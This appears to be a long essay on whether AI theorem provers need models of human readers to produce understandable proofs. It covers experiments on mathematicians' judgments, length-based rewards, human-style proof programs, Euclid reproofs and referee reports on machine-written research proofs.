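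The study's main limitation is that the statement is simple algebra, which all 38 participants had known for years. Their relevant knowledge didn't differ in any important way, so the study couldn't show what happens when readers' knowledge differs. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that if explanation depends on the reader's understanding, mathematicians should agree less about complicated proofs and proofs in specialized fields. Most of the machine-found proofs that people argue about are of these kinds.

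### Different readers, similar preferences

Two later studies compared groups with different levels of knowledge. In *Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?*, Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis (2022) collected ten explanations from ten mathematicians, then had 16 mathematicians and 32 undergraduates compare them. Each group made 320 comparisons. Each group's judgments were reliable, and the two groups largely agreed.

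This poses a difficulty for the second step of the argument. If a good explanation depends heavily on what the reader knows, students and their professors should often prefer different explanations. But mathematics undergraduates already share much of mathematicians' vocabulary and training, and the gap between a schoolchild and an algebraist is much wider.

The other study, *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023), asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates to choose the more beautiful equation in pairs drawn from a set of 20. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.846 with those of the Chinese mathematicians and at 0.781 with those of the undergraduates. All three groups ranked 1 + e^(iπ) = 0 first.

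Some of the differences may reflect what people had studied. The British mathematicians ranked the Gauss–Bonnet formula, which connects a surface's curvature to its overall shape, ninth of the 20 equations, while the undergraduates ranked it eighteenth. But knowledge can't explain all the differences. The British mathematicians ranked the rule that eˣ is its own derivative fifth, while the Chinese mathematicians, who must have known it just as well, ranked it sixteenth.

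Sa and colleagues then had 31 British mathematicians compare eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. The reliability was 0.643, lower than for the equations but still considerable. They suggest that Inglis and Aberdein found so much disagreement because people use rating scales differently. Two mathematicians might agree that one proof is more beautiful than another but disagree about whether either deserves to be called beautiful. This is plausible, but Sa and colleagues didn't have the same people both compare and rate the same proofs.

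Some of the variation may also come from people judging inconsistently. Sa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Semir Zeki's group in which 15 mathematicians judged the beauty of 60 equations twice, two to three weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of judgments was only 0.612. A model of a reader can't match her preferences perfectly if they change within a month.

A proof's reputation can also affect how mathematicians judge it. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* (2020), Inglis and Aberdein repeated their earlier study with 203 mathematicians and told half of them that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who were told this rated the proof more highly than those who weren't, while applied mathematicians showed no such difference. So mathematicians may agree about a famous proof partly because they know it is famous.

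These studies make it less likely that a system would need a separate model of every reader, but they don't show that it could do without information about readers. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2019), in *Functional explanation in mathematics*, propose that explanations are things that produce understanding, and they analyse this using a basic model of human memory. People might agree about explanations because they all have trouble keeping many new facts in mind at once. A designer could then set one limit for all readers on how much they must remember to follow a proof, though that limit would still be information about people.

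Even a widely shared preference can be hard to specify. In a doctoral thesis, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree on what is beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes it so. If the same is true of explanation, designers couldn't just ask mathematicians for a definition. They might have to collect many judgments and train a system to predict them, which would be the third grade of reader model.

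### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions, but the argument is about understanding, and people can like an explanation without learning much from it. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention "e-Proofs", narrated videos that used visual annotations to show how each line of a proof followed from earlier ones. Students liked them, but they did not measurably improve comprehension. Tao has a similar worry about overly smooth papers. Authors who struggle with a step often leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. A system trained on readers' immediate approval might remove them.

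A direct test of the second step would give both explanations of the p² − 1 theorem to schoolchildren and to algebraists, then ask each group a new question, such as whether the rule also works for 25, which is not prime. It does, since 25² − 1 = 26 × 24. Someone who understood either explanation could see why, because the proofs need only that p is not divisible by 2 or 3. None of the studies of mathematicians' judgments tested understanding in this way.

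Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite research on teaching that found an expertise-reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject. This finding supports the second step more directly than any survey of mathematicians' preferences, because it concerns learning and compares readers with different knowledge. But it supports only a modest reader model, since a system could adjust the amount of detail with only a rough idea of what its readers have studied.

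## The view that proofs can be made clear without modelling readers

On July 26, 2024, the day after DeepMind released AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, Jason Gross wrote in the thread Wieser had opened that a system would probably need human examples to learn to write idiomatic, understandable proofs. But he thought it could learn without them to write short proofs, or proofs that take little computation to check, because a computer can measure both properties.

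If short proofs also tend to be clear, a designer could encourage clear proofs by measuring length as well as whether the kernel accepts the proof, and the system would not need to know anything about its readers. Some measure besides correctness does seem necessary. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) introduces a benchmark with several automatic measures of proof quality, most of which are only weakly related to how often a model's proofs are correct. Training a system to be right more often may therefore do little to improve how well its proofs are written.

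### Training for short proofs

The simplest reward of this kind subtracts a little for every token in a proof:

```
reward = 1 − c × length    if Lean accepts the proof
reward = 0                 if Lean rejects it
```

If the constant c is 0.0005, a correct proof of 1,097 tokens earns 0.45, and a correct proof of 76 tokens earns 0.96. If c were 0.001, the longer proof would earn less than 0, so the system would earn more by failing.

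In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) shortened a Lean proof of a problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, from 1,097 tokens to 76. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to shorten proofs, starting with 145,000 machine-written proofs and no human examples of simplification. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of every proof, and Lean rejected the ones that didn't work. If the shortest remaining version was at least 20 percent shorter than the original, the researchers trained the model to turn the original into the new version. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

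They also trained a version by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with the fraction of the original length it removed, which is 0.93 for the Putnam proof. A correct rewrite never gets a lower reward than a failed one, so they didn't have to choose c.

To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes steps that do nothing. The model then rewrites the proof many times, keeps the shortest version that Lean accepts, and starts again from that version. Eight rounds of this shortened 194 proofs of high-school competition problems by 87.9 percent on average, and 75 proofs of Putnam problems by 57.2 percent. With many more attempts, it also removed about half of each of four olympiad proofs from 2025 written by another AI system, Seed-Prover.

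The longest proofs generally shrank the least. One Seed-Prover proof had 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as the ordinary written proof. After being shortened by 44 percent, it was probably still about nine times as long.

Counting tokens penalizes much of the clutter that AlphaProof's own penalty missed, such as stray symbols and the useless `congr 26`.

Developers also have reasons for shortening proofs that are unrelated to readers. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, more than a quarter of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals, and a model trained on shortened proofs became slightly better at proving new theorems. They hope that people will also find the shortened proofs easier to understand, but their experiments measured length, speed and value as training data.

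### Where short proofs explain nothing

The schoolchild's explanation of why p² − 1 is divisible by 24 included a smaller fact, that the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. It is enough to check the remainders below 8, which Lean can do with a one-word proof:

```
theorem odd_square : ∀ r : Nat, r < 8 → r % 2 = 1 → r * r % 8 = 1 := by
  decide
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder after division. The tactic `decide` tries all eight values of r and finds that the odd ones have squares 1, 9, 25 and 49, which each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The schoolchild's argument about neighbouring even numbers explains why, but it takes more code, so a reward for short proofs favours `decide`. Penalising checking time would barely help, because `decide` checks the eight cases almost instantly.

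Gu and colleagues saw the same thing in longer proofs. Some of their shortened proofs ran much more slowly because the model had replaced an efficient method with a brute-force check of every case. They then had the system minimize Lean's count of computing work instead of length, which is close to Gross's other suggestion. This got rid of the slow proofs, and the results were still much shorter than the originals. But minimizing the count doesn't penalize brute force that runs quickly.

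*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a system that deletes unused steps and tries 15 standard tactics in place of longer code. The system mostly leaves alone any steps in which the proof's author named a lemma or laid out the cases, and it does not replace a specialized procedure with a more general one. Bourigault says that these restrictions reflect a preference about how easy code is to maintain and have nothing to do with correctness. The system therefore includes a person's judgment about good code, but only as a few fixed instructions. Bourigault does not claim that the results are more readable.

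Her measurements suggest that trimming has a limited effect. One pass of LeanPolish removed 19.7 percent of the tokens from one system's proofs of high-school problems, but only 1.3 percent from AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam and at most 0.5 percent from the olympiad proofs of another system, Aristotle. It removed 0.27 percent from a sample of Mathlib. If AxiomProver's proofs are hard to read, the waste that LeanPolish can find is not the main reason.

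Length alone doesn't distinguish human proofs from machine proofs either. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean were already shorter than Mathlib's.

### Computations that are easy to follow

Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who helps maintain Mathlib, thinks handing more of a proof to the computer can make it clearer. In *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics* (2024), she argues that a good formal proof has a "short and simple recipe", which is different from the proof itself being short.

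One of Macbeth's examples comes from the classification of repeating wallpaper patterns. The task is to find all whole numbers p ≤ q ≤ r, with p at least 2, for which 1/p + 1/q + 1/r = 1. A textbook proof works through the possibilities in a few terse sentences. Her Lean proof, written with Anne Baanen, describes how to find the possibilities. Since 1/p is the largest of the three fractions, it is at least 1/3, so p is 2 or 3. For each p, the same reasoning leaves only a few values of q, and the equation then determines r. If p = 2, then either q is 3 and r is 6, or q and r are both 4. If p = 3, then q and r are both 3. A reader who understands this method doesn't need to see the computer work through the cases.

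Macbeth defends even brute force in some cases. The Kochen–Specker theorem, from quantum mechanics, rules out colouring every direction in space red or green so that any three perpendicular directions include exactly one green. Asher Peres proved it using just 33 directions. He used symmetry to fix the first few colours, then followed the forced choices to a contradiction. John Harrison's 2005 formal proof skips the symmetry. It picks an uncoloured direction, tries both colours, fills in whatever follows, and repeats until every branch fails. Macbeth finds this easier to grasp, because the symmetry argument mainly serves to make the search short enough to do by hand.

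In a later talk, Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, recommended proofs with a few large steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise purpose. She described this style as "hard to write but easy to read". One of her examples is an olympiad problem from 1983 about a triangle with sides a, b and c, which asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative. Her solution starts with another expression:

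```
  (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)²
+ (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)²
+ (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²
```

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so the factors without squares are positive. The squares can't be negative, so the whole expression can't be either. A computer can verify that expanding it gives twice the expression in the problem.

Macbeth's proof and AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 olympiad problem, which uses `nlinarith`, both leave the algebra to a computer. Macbeth's proof shows the reader the key expression, while `nlinarith` finds a suitable combination without showing it. But Macbeth's proof doesn't explain how anyone would think of the expression.

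She had seen few AI-generated proofs in this style. She suggested that some of the tactics might be too new, and that people rarely write this way, so the systems have few examples to learn from. One tactic replaces itself with the result of its computation, so its name doesn't appear in the finished code.

Macbeth asked whether developers could reward AI systems for patterns that people find clear. They could penalize a standard expansion slightly and an open-ended search more, but they would have to decide which algorithms readers know. In another of her examples, the computer uses a Gröbner basis, a standard tool for working out which equations follow from others. Macbeth thinks a reader can see at a glance that the tool can handle the problem. This holds only for readers who know what a Gröbner basis does, so the reward would require at least the simplest kind of reader model, a list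 of what readers have learned.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

A proof can also become clearer when its author moves part of it into a separate lemma. Macbeth describes an argument that appears in the proofs of two well-known theorems about very different subjects. When Yury Kudryashov formalized one of the theorems in 2020, he noticed that the argument worked for any function that never shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. He gave such functions a name and proved their basic properties once. Two years later, Daniel Roca González used these results to reduce a paragraph in the proof of the other theorem to one sentence.

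A computer can look for lemmas that shorten many proofs without knowing anything about readers. If the same 40-line argument appears in ten proofs, proving it once as a lemma saves most of the 360 repeated lines. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) tests the idea that a lemma is valuable if its proof helps compress a large collection of other proofs. The lemmas are meant for automated theorem provers, but mathematicians also value lemmas they can use many times.

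AI-written Lean libraries currently do badly by this measure. *Lean Census* (2026) reports that their proofs are longer than those in human-written libraries, and that more of their text belongs to results used only once. However, one-off proofs by members of the Mathlib community are also long, so the difference may partly reflect the code's purpose. It is still unclear whether such statistics match reviewers' judgments of quality.

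In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) judged that no simple measurement was good enough, because rewarding short code can encourage unreadable shortcuts and rewarding more lemmas can encourage pointless ones. Their system instead uses language models to pick out useful fragments of a finished proof, turn them into more general lemmas, prove those, and rewrite the original proof to use them.

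They compared it with Claude following existing instructions for reorganizing Lean code. On 96 proofs of Putnam problems, the average readability score rose from 3.67 to 4.18. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam, it rose from 3.99 to 4.26. The new system cut fewer words from those 12 proofs, 4.5 percent compared with 8.3 percent, so cutting more words does not always make a proof more readable.

An AI judge gave these scores. People who reviewed 28 of the problems preferred the same version as the judge 75 percent of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. The method also relies on models trained on human writing and on scoring rules that penalize "broad tactics that hide the main proof idea". Fu and colleagues improved readability partly by giving up the restriction that makes Gross's suggestion attractive here.

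The best level of generality may also depend on the reader. Macbeth argues that formal mathematics should use more abstraction than ordinary papers do, because a reader can look up an unfamiliar idea at once and trust that it applies. But she grants that abstractions put readers off for psychological reasons, so we can't tell from compression alone when a lemma has become too abstract for its audience.

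### When a better proof needs a new idea

Gross also doubted that improving a proof is always easier than finding one. He imagined having a brute-force proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers up to 10^100, though no computer could produce one. Shortening it to the length of Wiles's proof would mean discovering something like Wiles's proof, which Gross thought would be about as hard as proving the theorem from scratch.

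His example shows the limits of deleting steps and merging repetitions. One could tidy every case in AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 and still have no general facts about the function f. A system would need to look for another proof to find such facts.

The example also offers some support for short proofs. When a theorem covers an enormous number of cases, a short and quickly checked proof can't treat them one by one, so it has to use something the cases have in common. A reward for brevity and quick checking would then favour a proof with an idea in it. The theorem about odd squares has only eight cases, so the same reward would favour checking each one.

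Machines have also become much better at discovery since Gross made his objection. A system that can prove a hard theorem might be able to look for a second, shorter proof without any examples from people. That proof might still be hard to read, because people may not find the idea that shortens it natural.

### A program that reasons like a person

Designers could instead make a system search for proofs the way people do from the start. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, did this for simple problems, mostly about spaces in which one can measure distance. They studied how mathematicians solve routine problems and wrote the steps into their program's rules, rather than having it learn from examples or ratings.

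One problem is to prove that the overlap of two open sets A and B is open. A set is open if, for every point in it, all points within some positive distance are also in the set. The program takes a point x in both sets. Since A is open, every point within some distance η of x is in A, and since B is open, every point within some distance θ is in B. The program must find a distance δ that works for both sets. It postpones choosing δ, works out that δ must be at most η and at most θ, and then takes the smaller of the two.

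At each stage, the program makes the first move it can from a list ordered by priority. It never backtracks, because Ganesalingam and Gowers wanted it to avoid anything a good mathematician wouldn't do. Each kind of move has a sentence template, so the program can write up the proof in the order it made the moves. A second pass removes repetition. For example, if a sentence has just established that x is in A, the next one can start "Therefore, since A is open" without repeating that fact.

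AlphaProof may also have left its steps in the order it found them, and readers were baffled. A proof written in that order is clear only if the search resembles human reasoning.

Ganesalingam and Gowers tested the program's writing on Gowers's blog. For each of five problems, they posted three proofs, one by the program, one by an undergraduate and one by a doctoral student. At first they asked readers only to comment on clarity and style. Nobody suspected that a machine had written any of the proofs, though readers usually preferred the human versions.

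They then revealed that one version of each proof was the program's and asked readers to pick it out. Each problem received more than 300 votes, and the problem about overlapping open sets received 1,260. On that problem, 628 people (about 50 percent) chose correctly, but only 266 of them said they were certain. Another 206 people were certain that one of the human proofs was the program's. Across the five problems, between 43 and 61 percent chose correctly, compared with the roughly 33 percent expected from random guessing.

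Many voters noticed that one version of every proof ended with "we are done", which made the program easier to spot. But the poll was open to anyone, and experienced mathematicians may have spotted the program more easily than other voters did. The poll also did not test whether readers understood the proofs. It does show that a program can write acceptable mathematical prose without learning from readers' reactions.

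But the program still used information about readers, which its designers had built into its rules. Ganesalingam and Gowers note that programs that generate language normally draw on "models of the intended audience". They could use something much simpler because short proofs obey a strict convention, in which each sentence follows from what came before. They explain this convention by the way mathematicians read, checking one sentence at a time. The rule about repetition likewise relies on readers remembering the previous sentence.

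Many readers disliked the program's wordy treatment of distances and wanted it to use a standard shorthand. Others wanted it to state its new goal after unpacking a definition, or to stop explaining at length how it chose quantities such as δ. Ganesalingam and Gowers thought the first two problems would be easy to fix, but each fix would add something to the rules that they had learned from readers.

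Under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, the program has a human model because it imitates human thinking. But its designers chose everything in that model, and anyone can inspect the rules. The method's main weakness is that nobody has shown that hand-written rules like these would be enough for research mathematics. Existing programs could already solve all the test problems.

### Leaving the explanation to people

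A prover could work with less information about people if people did all the explaining. This is roughly what happened with AlphaProof in 2024, when Lean experts added comments to its proofs. AlphaProof needed no information about readers because the experts already understood their audience.

Macbeth did similar work on other AI-generated proofs for her talk. One problem, from a 1987 competition, asks about whole numbers x and y for which y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. In her cleaned-up version, she notes that y² is at most 517, so y must be between −22 and 22, and leaves the computer to check those cases. She also found that much of another machine proof was irrelevant, because the model's tactics could do more than the proof used them for.

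People sometimes prefer to ignore the machine's proof. By August 2024, Joseph Myers had submitted to Mathlib his own Lean proofs of the three problems AlphaProof had solved. He followed human solutions, including one for problem 2 that was simpler than those on the original list. Eric Wieser believed that Myers had not referred to AlphaProof's versions. Myers could work without them because people already knew good solutions. When a machine is the first to prove something, an expositor may have only the machine's proof to work from.

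Macbeth's talk also quotes a nightmare that Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which an AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to work out what it means. The Lean proof that Alpöge and Claude released in November 2026 has 17 million lines. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days just to read it.

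Leaving people to explain the proofs that machines find is reasonable for an occasional important theorem, but machines can produce proofs much faster than people can write about them. If the expositors hand the work to a separate AI explainer, that system will need some information about readers. The prover can still make proofs easier to explain without that information, by removing useless steps and stating repeated arguments once.

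## Whether learning from human mathematics makes proofs readable

Kim Morrison thought AlphaProof's strange syntax came more from practising against Lean than from training on human proofs. If machine proofs are hard to read because the systems were trained on too few human examples, developers who want readable proofs need to train them on mathematics that people write for one another. But if systems trained on vast amounts of human mathematics also write opaque proofs, human data isn't enough, and part of the cause must be what developers reward.

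AlphaProof can't settle whether learning from human mathematics makes proofs readable, because it trained on human text and Mathlib as well as its own proofs. Claude learned from far more human writing and still produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can simply sit down and read. Training on human data therefore doesn't guarantee a readable proof, though it may still help.

### Longer proofs that were easier to read

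At the 2025 olympiad, the start-up Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover also produced Lean proofs. Lean users discussed the proofs in Alex Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025). Justin Asher was struck by their length. Aristotle's solution to problem 1 was 96,000 characters long, while he put AlphaProof's solution to the previous year's problem 1 at 6,400. Joseph Myers replied that the long proofs felt "a lot more readable" than AlphaProof's.

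Myers knew AlphaProof's problems well because he had written his own Lean proofs of them. Asher agreed that AlphaProof's code could be hard to read and debug. But this was one expert's passing impression of proofs of different problems, and nobody measured how well readers understood either set of proofs.

Much of the extra length came from a tactic called `have`, which states an intermediate fact and proves it before going on. Here is the theorem about even numbers in that style, with a comment:

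```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  -- Doubling n gives 2 × n, so n itself can serve as k.
  have h : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
  exact ⟨n, h⟩
```

This is longer than the original proof but easier for a newcomer to follow, because it states the key fact. A system rewarded for short proofs would leave that fact out. Myers thought `have` could be a good way to structure a proof, although Mathlib contributors would usually split a long proof into many short lemmas. Some of Aristotle's code was also ugly. Asher quoted one line that contains the same long expression six times.

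*Aristotle* (2025), a paper by Harmonic's team, describes how the Aristotle system started as a pretrained language model and then improved by reinforcement learning on proofs that its own search had found. AlphaProof's training was broadly similar, but Aristotle uses ordinary language at nearly every stage. For a hard theorem, it first writes an informal proof and breaks this into lemmas that should each have a very short proof. It then translates the lemmas' statements into Lean and tries to prove them. If it fails, it keeps the lemmas it has proved and suggests new ones.

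Human proofs also influenced which examples Aristotle learned from. When a training problem came with an informal proof, an automatic judge estimated whether Aristotle's formal proof followed it, and the developers left out formal proofs that didn't appear to. After a search, the system tidies its code and looks for steps it can skip.

Early in training, Aristotle's developers forced the model to write comments in its code. Later it wrote them everywhere without being forced, even though it was learning only from whether its proofs succeeded. Before each step, the model reasons in hidden text that it can't see later. The comments remain visible, so it can use them to keep track of its plan. Such notes would not have helped AlphaProof, which saw only Lean's current state.

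So a system may leave helpful explanations because it has to reread its own work, even if nobody rewards it for helping people. These notes may not suit a person, but Aristotle writes them in a language it learned from people. Any of these differences could explain Myers's impression. Since AlphaProof had also trained on human text, we can't tell from the comparison how much that text contributed.

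### Three language models reprove Euclid

The November 2026 study *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared human and machine proofs of the same theorems. The researchers had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook from around 300 BC. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

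For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite. The list contained definitions, postulates, "common notions" (such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), and earlier propositions. The researchers withheld the human proof, which they took from Thomas Heath's English translation. But the models' training data almost certainly included the *Elements*, so they could have learned Euclid's way of proving things from it.

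The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites propositions 4, 8 and 15 and another cites 4, 15, 16 and 20, they share two results out of five, an overlap of 0.4. On average, the three runs of Opus overlapped by about 0.68 with one another, but only by about 0.37 with Heath.

This gap should be interpreted cautiously. One would expect a model to resemble itself, although proofs by different models were also generally closer to one another than to Heath's. Opus also cited about 7.7 results per proposition, compared with Heath's 4.1, so even if it had cited everything Heath did, a typical overlap would have been only a little over 0.5. The study also has no second human author for comparison, and two textbook writers working independently might share fewer than half their citations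 too.

The table compares the proofs in more detail. "Different route" means that an AI judge found a valid argument that differed from Heath's in more than its level of detail. Human experts corrected some of the judgments for Opus.

| Proofs | Average length in words | Citations to foundations | Different route from Heath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath | 314 | 13% | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 40% | 27% |
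| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |

Fable followed Heath's route in nearly every proposition, yet its proofs were the longest and had about three times his share of citations to foundations. So much of the difference must come from how much the models spell out. Heath's text often uses a definition without citing it, while the researchers told the models to list everything they used.

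The models also re-proved results they could have cited. Where Opus took a different route from Heath, about 47 percent of the citations found only in its version were to results that Heath's proof relied on indirectly, through the theorems he cited. The researchers suggest that people cite an established theorem to save effort, whereas the models worked from a single list in which all the permitted results had equal standing.

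Going back to the foundations need not make a proof harder to understand. Opus's and Heath's proofs of Proposition 18 of Book 5 had no citations in common. In modern terms, the proposition states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems. Opus worked directly from Euclid's definition, under which a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd.

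A direct proof from this definition can be short. We compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, the first is always greater, and the same is true for c and d. If n is larger, we can subtract mb from both, which leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By assumption, this gives the same answer as comparing mc with (n − m)d. Some readers would surely prefer this to a proof by contradiction. The study measured citation patterns and didn't test whether anyone understood either version.

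Its results still count against the idea that models pick up human habits just by reading human mathematics. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions hardly changed its citations. Presenting earlier theorems in a separate table helped slightly, but 42 to 48 percent of the model's citations still went to foundations. The researchers think that training on human proofs or building citation preferences into the training objective might work better.

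The models also departed from Heath more often when his proofs were long. Opus took a different route in about 10 percent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 percent of those with the longest. Long proofs leave more room for alternatives, so the differences might be even larger in research mathematics, though nobody has repeated the study there.

### What referees made of the writing

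In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had experts read machine-written research proofs. Mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they had found but not published. Four AI systems produced 39 attempts, and at least two referees read each one without knowing which system had written it. All four systems ran on general-purpose language models, so they had learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

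The referees gave most weight to correctness. They commented on the exposition but didn't score it separately, and the organisers told them that a correct, comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions" however badly written it was. Seventeen attempts passed, five of them as "essentially flawless". These grades are weak evidence of clarity, so the comments are more useful for judging it.

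Two of the "essentially flawless" attempts solved problem 6, about vectors on a grid associated with a tree-shaped network. One referee wrote that the first solution's technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was hard to check line by line. Another described the second as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A proof for problem 5 was new and correct and impressed its referees, but they wanted the author to explain beforehand why its first lemma mattered.

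A common complaint was that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and rushed the difficult ones. One solution justified that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Others cited "standard arguments" for the crucial claim when it didn't follow from them. Tao has the same complaint about AI writing, and adds that it often doesn't relate a result to earlier work or give the overview a reader needs to decide whether the proof is worth reading.

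In failed attempts, the rushed step may reflect a gap in the mathematics more than a fault in the writing, since a system that can't prove the hard part has no details to add there. The criticisms of problem 6 are better evidence about the writing, because those proofs were complete.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 1, in computability theory, was the best written of the four, and the referees thought it perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human solution. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote a proof for the same problem that was so pedantic that referees struggled to follow its train of thought, even though the system is a program that calls ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times. On problem 7, in topology, one referee ranked ChatGPT's solution among the two best written, and another called UCLA's the worst.

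The two systems used the same language model, with everything it had learned from people, so a lack of human examples can't explain why one wrote worse than the other. One possible explanation is that repeated checking leads a system to add detail wherever a checker might object, but the referees' reports are not enough to confirm this.

Some of the machine proofs clearly drew on human ones. Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem he had proved earlier about paper Möbius bands. Two systems reproduced his arguments, down to the letters he used as labels, but did not cite his paper, leaving readers without a pointer to the original explanation.

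First Proof's organisers scored exposition separately in the next round (*Third Batch*, 2026). In October, First Proof (2026) announced that the best system, ProofCouncil, had answered nine of ten new problems correctly, but that exposition was still "generally weak". About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, and since only one answer was wrong, some of these must have been correct. Four of its answers received full marks for exposition (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed.

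### Better data or a different reward

From human text, a system learns much of what readers need, such as a shared vocabulary and the usual form of a paper. In some cases this also seems to be enough for good exposition. But the part of a new proof that most needs explaining is one that no earlier text explains. The system has to work out which step will be new to its readers, and the referees' comments suggest that current systems often fail to do this.

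*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* argues that these systems write illegible proofs because nothing in their training favours legible ones. The reward depends only on the proof checker's verdict. This explanation fits AlphaProof well but Aristotle less well, since Aristotle's proofs still had comments after training that rewarded successful proofs. It is plausible for the other systems, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same human text, reward only one for clarity, and ask mathematicians to read their proofs.

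The evidence is even weaker on whether systems need to learn from human writing to produce readable proofs. AlphaProof, Aristotle, the models that re-proved Euclid and the First Proof systems all learned from it. Comparing them can show that such training isn't sufficient for readability, but not what a system would write without it.

### The AlphaZero test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed testing a prover that has learned no human mathematics. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, he described this "AlphaZero test" in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025 and again in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026. The prover would start with no outside data or theory, as AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. It would then receive a conjecture that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan made in 1916, in Ramanujan's own formulation,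 and have to determine whether it is true.

The conjecture is easy to state. Multiply out the infinite product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…, which begins

```
x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + …
```

Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the number in front of xᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limits are about ±90.5, and the number is −24. For p = 3 they are about ±842, and the number is 252. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s, using a large body of geometry that mathematicians developed long after Ramanujan made the conjecture.

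Sarnak expects the prover to fail here and on most other theorems whose known proofs depend on large theories. He thinks mathematicians rely on theories to understand ideas and communicate them to one another. A machine that works alone has nobody to communicate with, so it might never develop theories. He expects provers that start from human mathematics to extend existing theories in elementary ways, much as the program Stockfish extends human chess theory.

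But theories save work, just as reusable lemmas do, so a machine trained without human data might still build them. How much it built would depend on its memory and computing power. A person can't keep a million special cases in mind and has to look for the idea that unites them, but a machine might need less computation to go through the cases than to find that idea. The models that reproved Euclid often went back to the definitions even when a suitable theorem was on their list. This added a few hundred words, which is little extra work for a model.

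AI systems have proved much harder theorems since Sarnak first described the test, but the famous results of 2026 don't refute his prediction, because the systems that produced them had first learned human theories. The essay places OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof on the Stockfish side because it built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand.

If Sarnak is right, a system needs human mathematics to prove deep theorems, so designers will have to supply it even if they don't care about readers. If he is wrong and a prover passes by inventing its own theories, mathematicians could try to learn them, though they might involve concepts that no person would have chosen. A prover might also pass without any theory. Sarnak says that people would then know that important statements were true without understanding why, and would have to "rethink what mathematics is".

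## Whether understanding can be recovered after a proof is found

Since Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof on November 20, 2026, mathematicians have known that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. If they can work out the ideas in such a proof afterwards, designers have less reason to build provers that write readable proofs. The two weeks since the release are the largest test so far of whether they can. For comparison, experts understood two other AI-found results from the same month much sooner.

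### What the hypothesis states

There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The standard estimate, based on the rule that a number near x has about a 1 in log x chance of being prime, gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, once x is above a few thousand, the estimate is never off by more than √x × log x/(8π), or about 550 for a million. Yates (2026) describes this in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* as the primes never straying too far from the expected pattern.

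Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …
```

The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime, which connects it to the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

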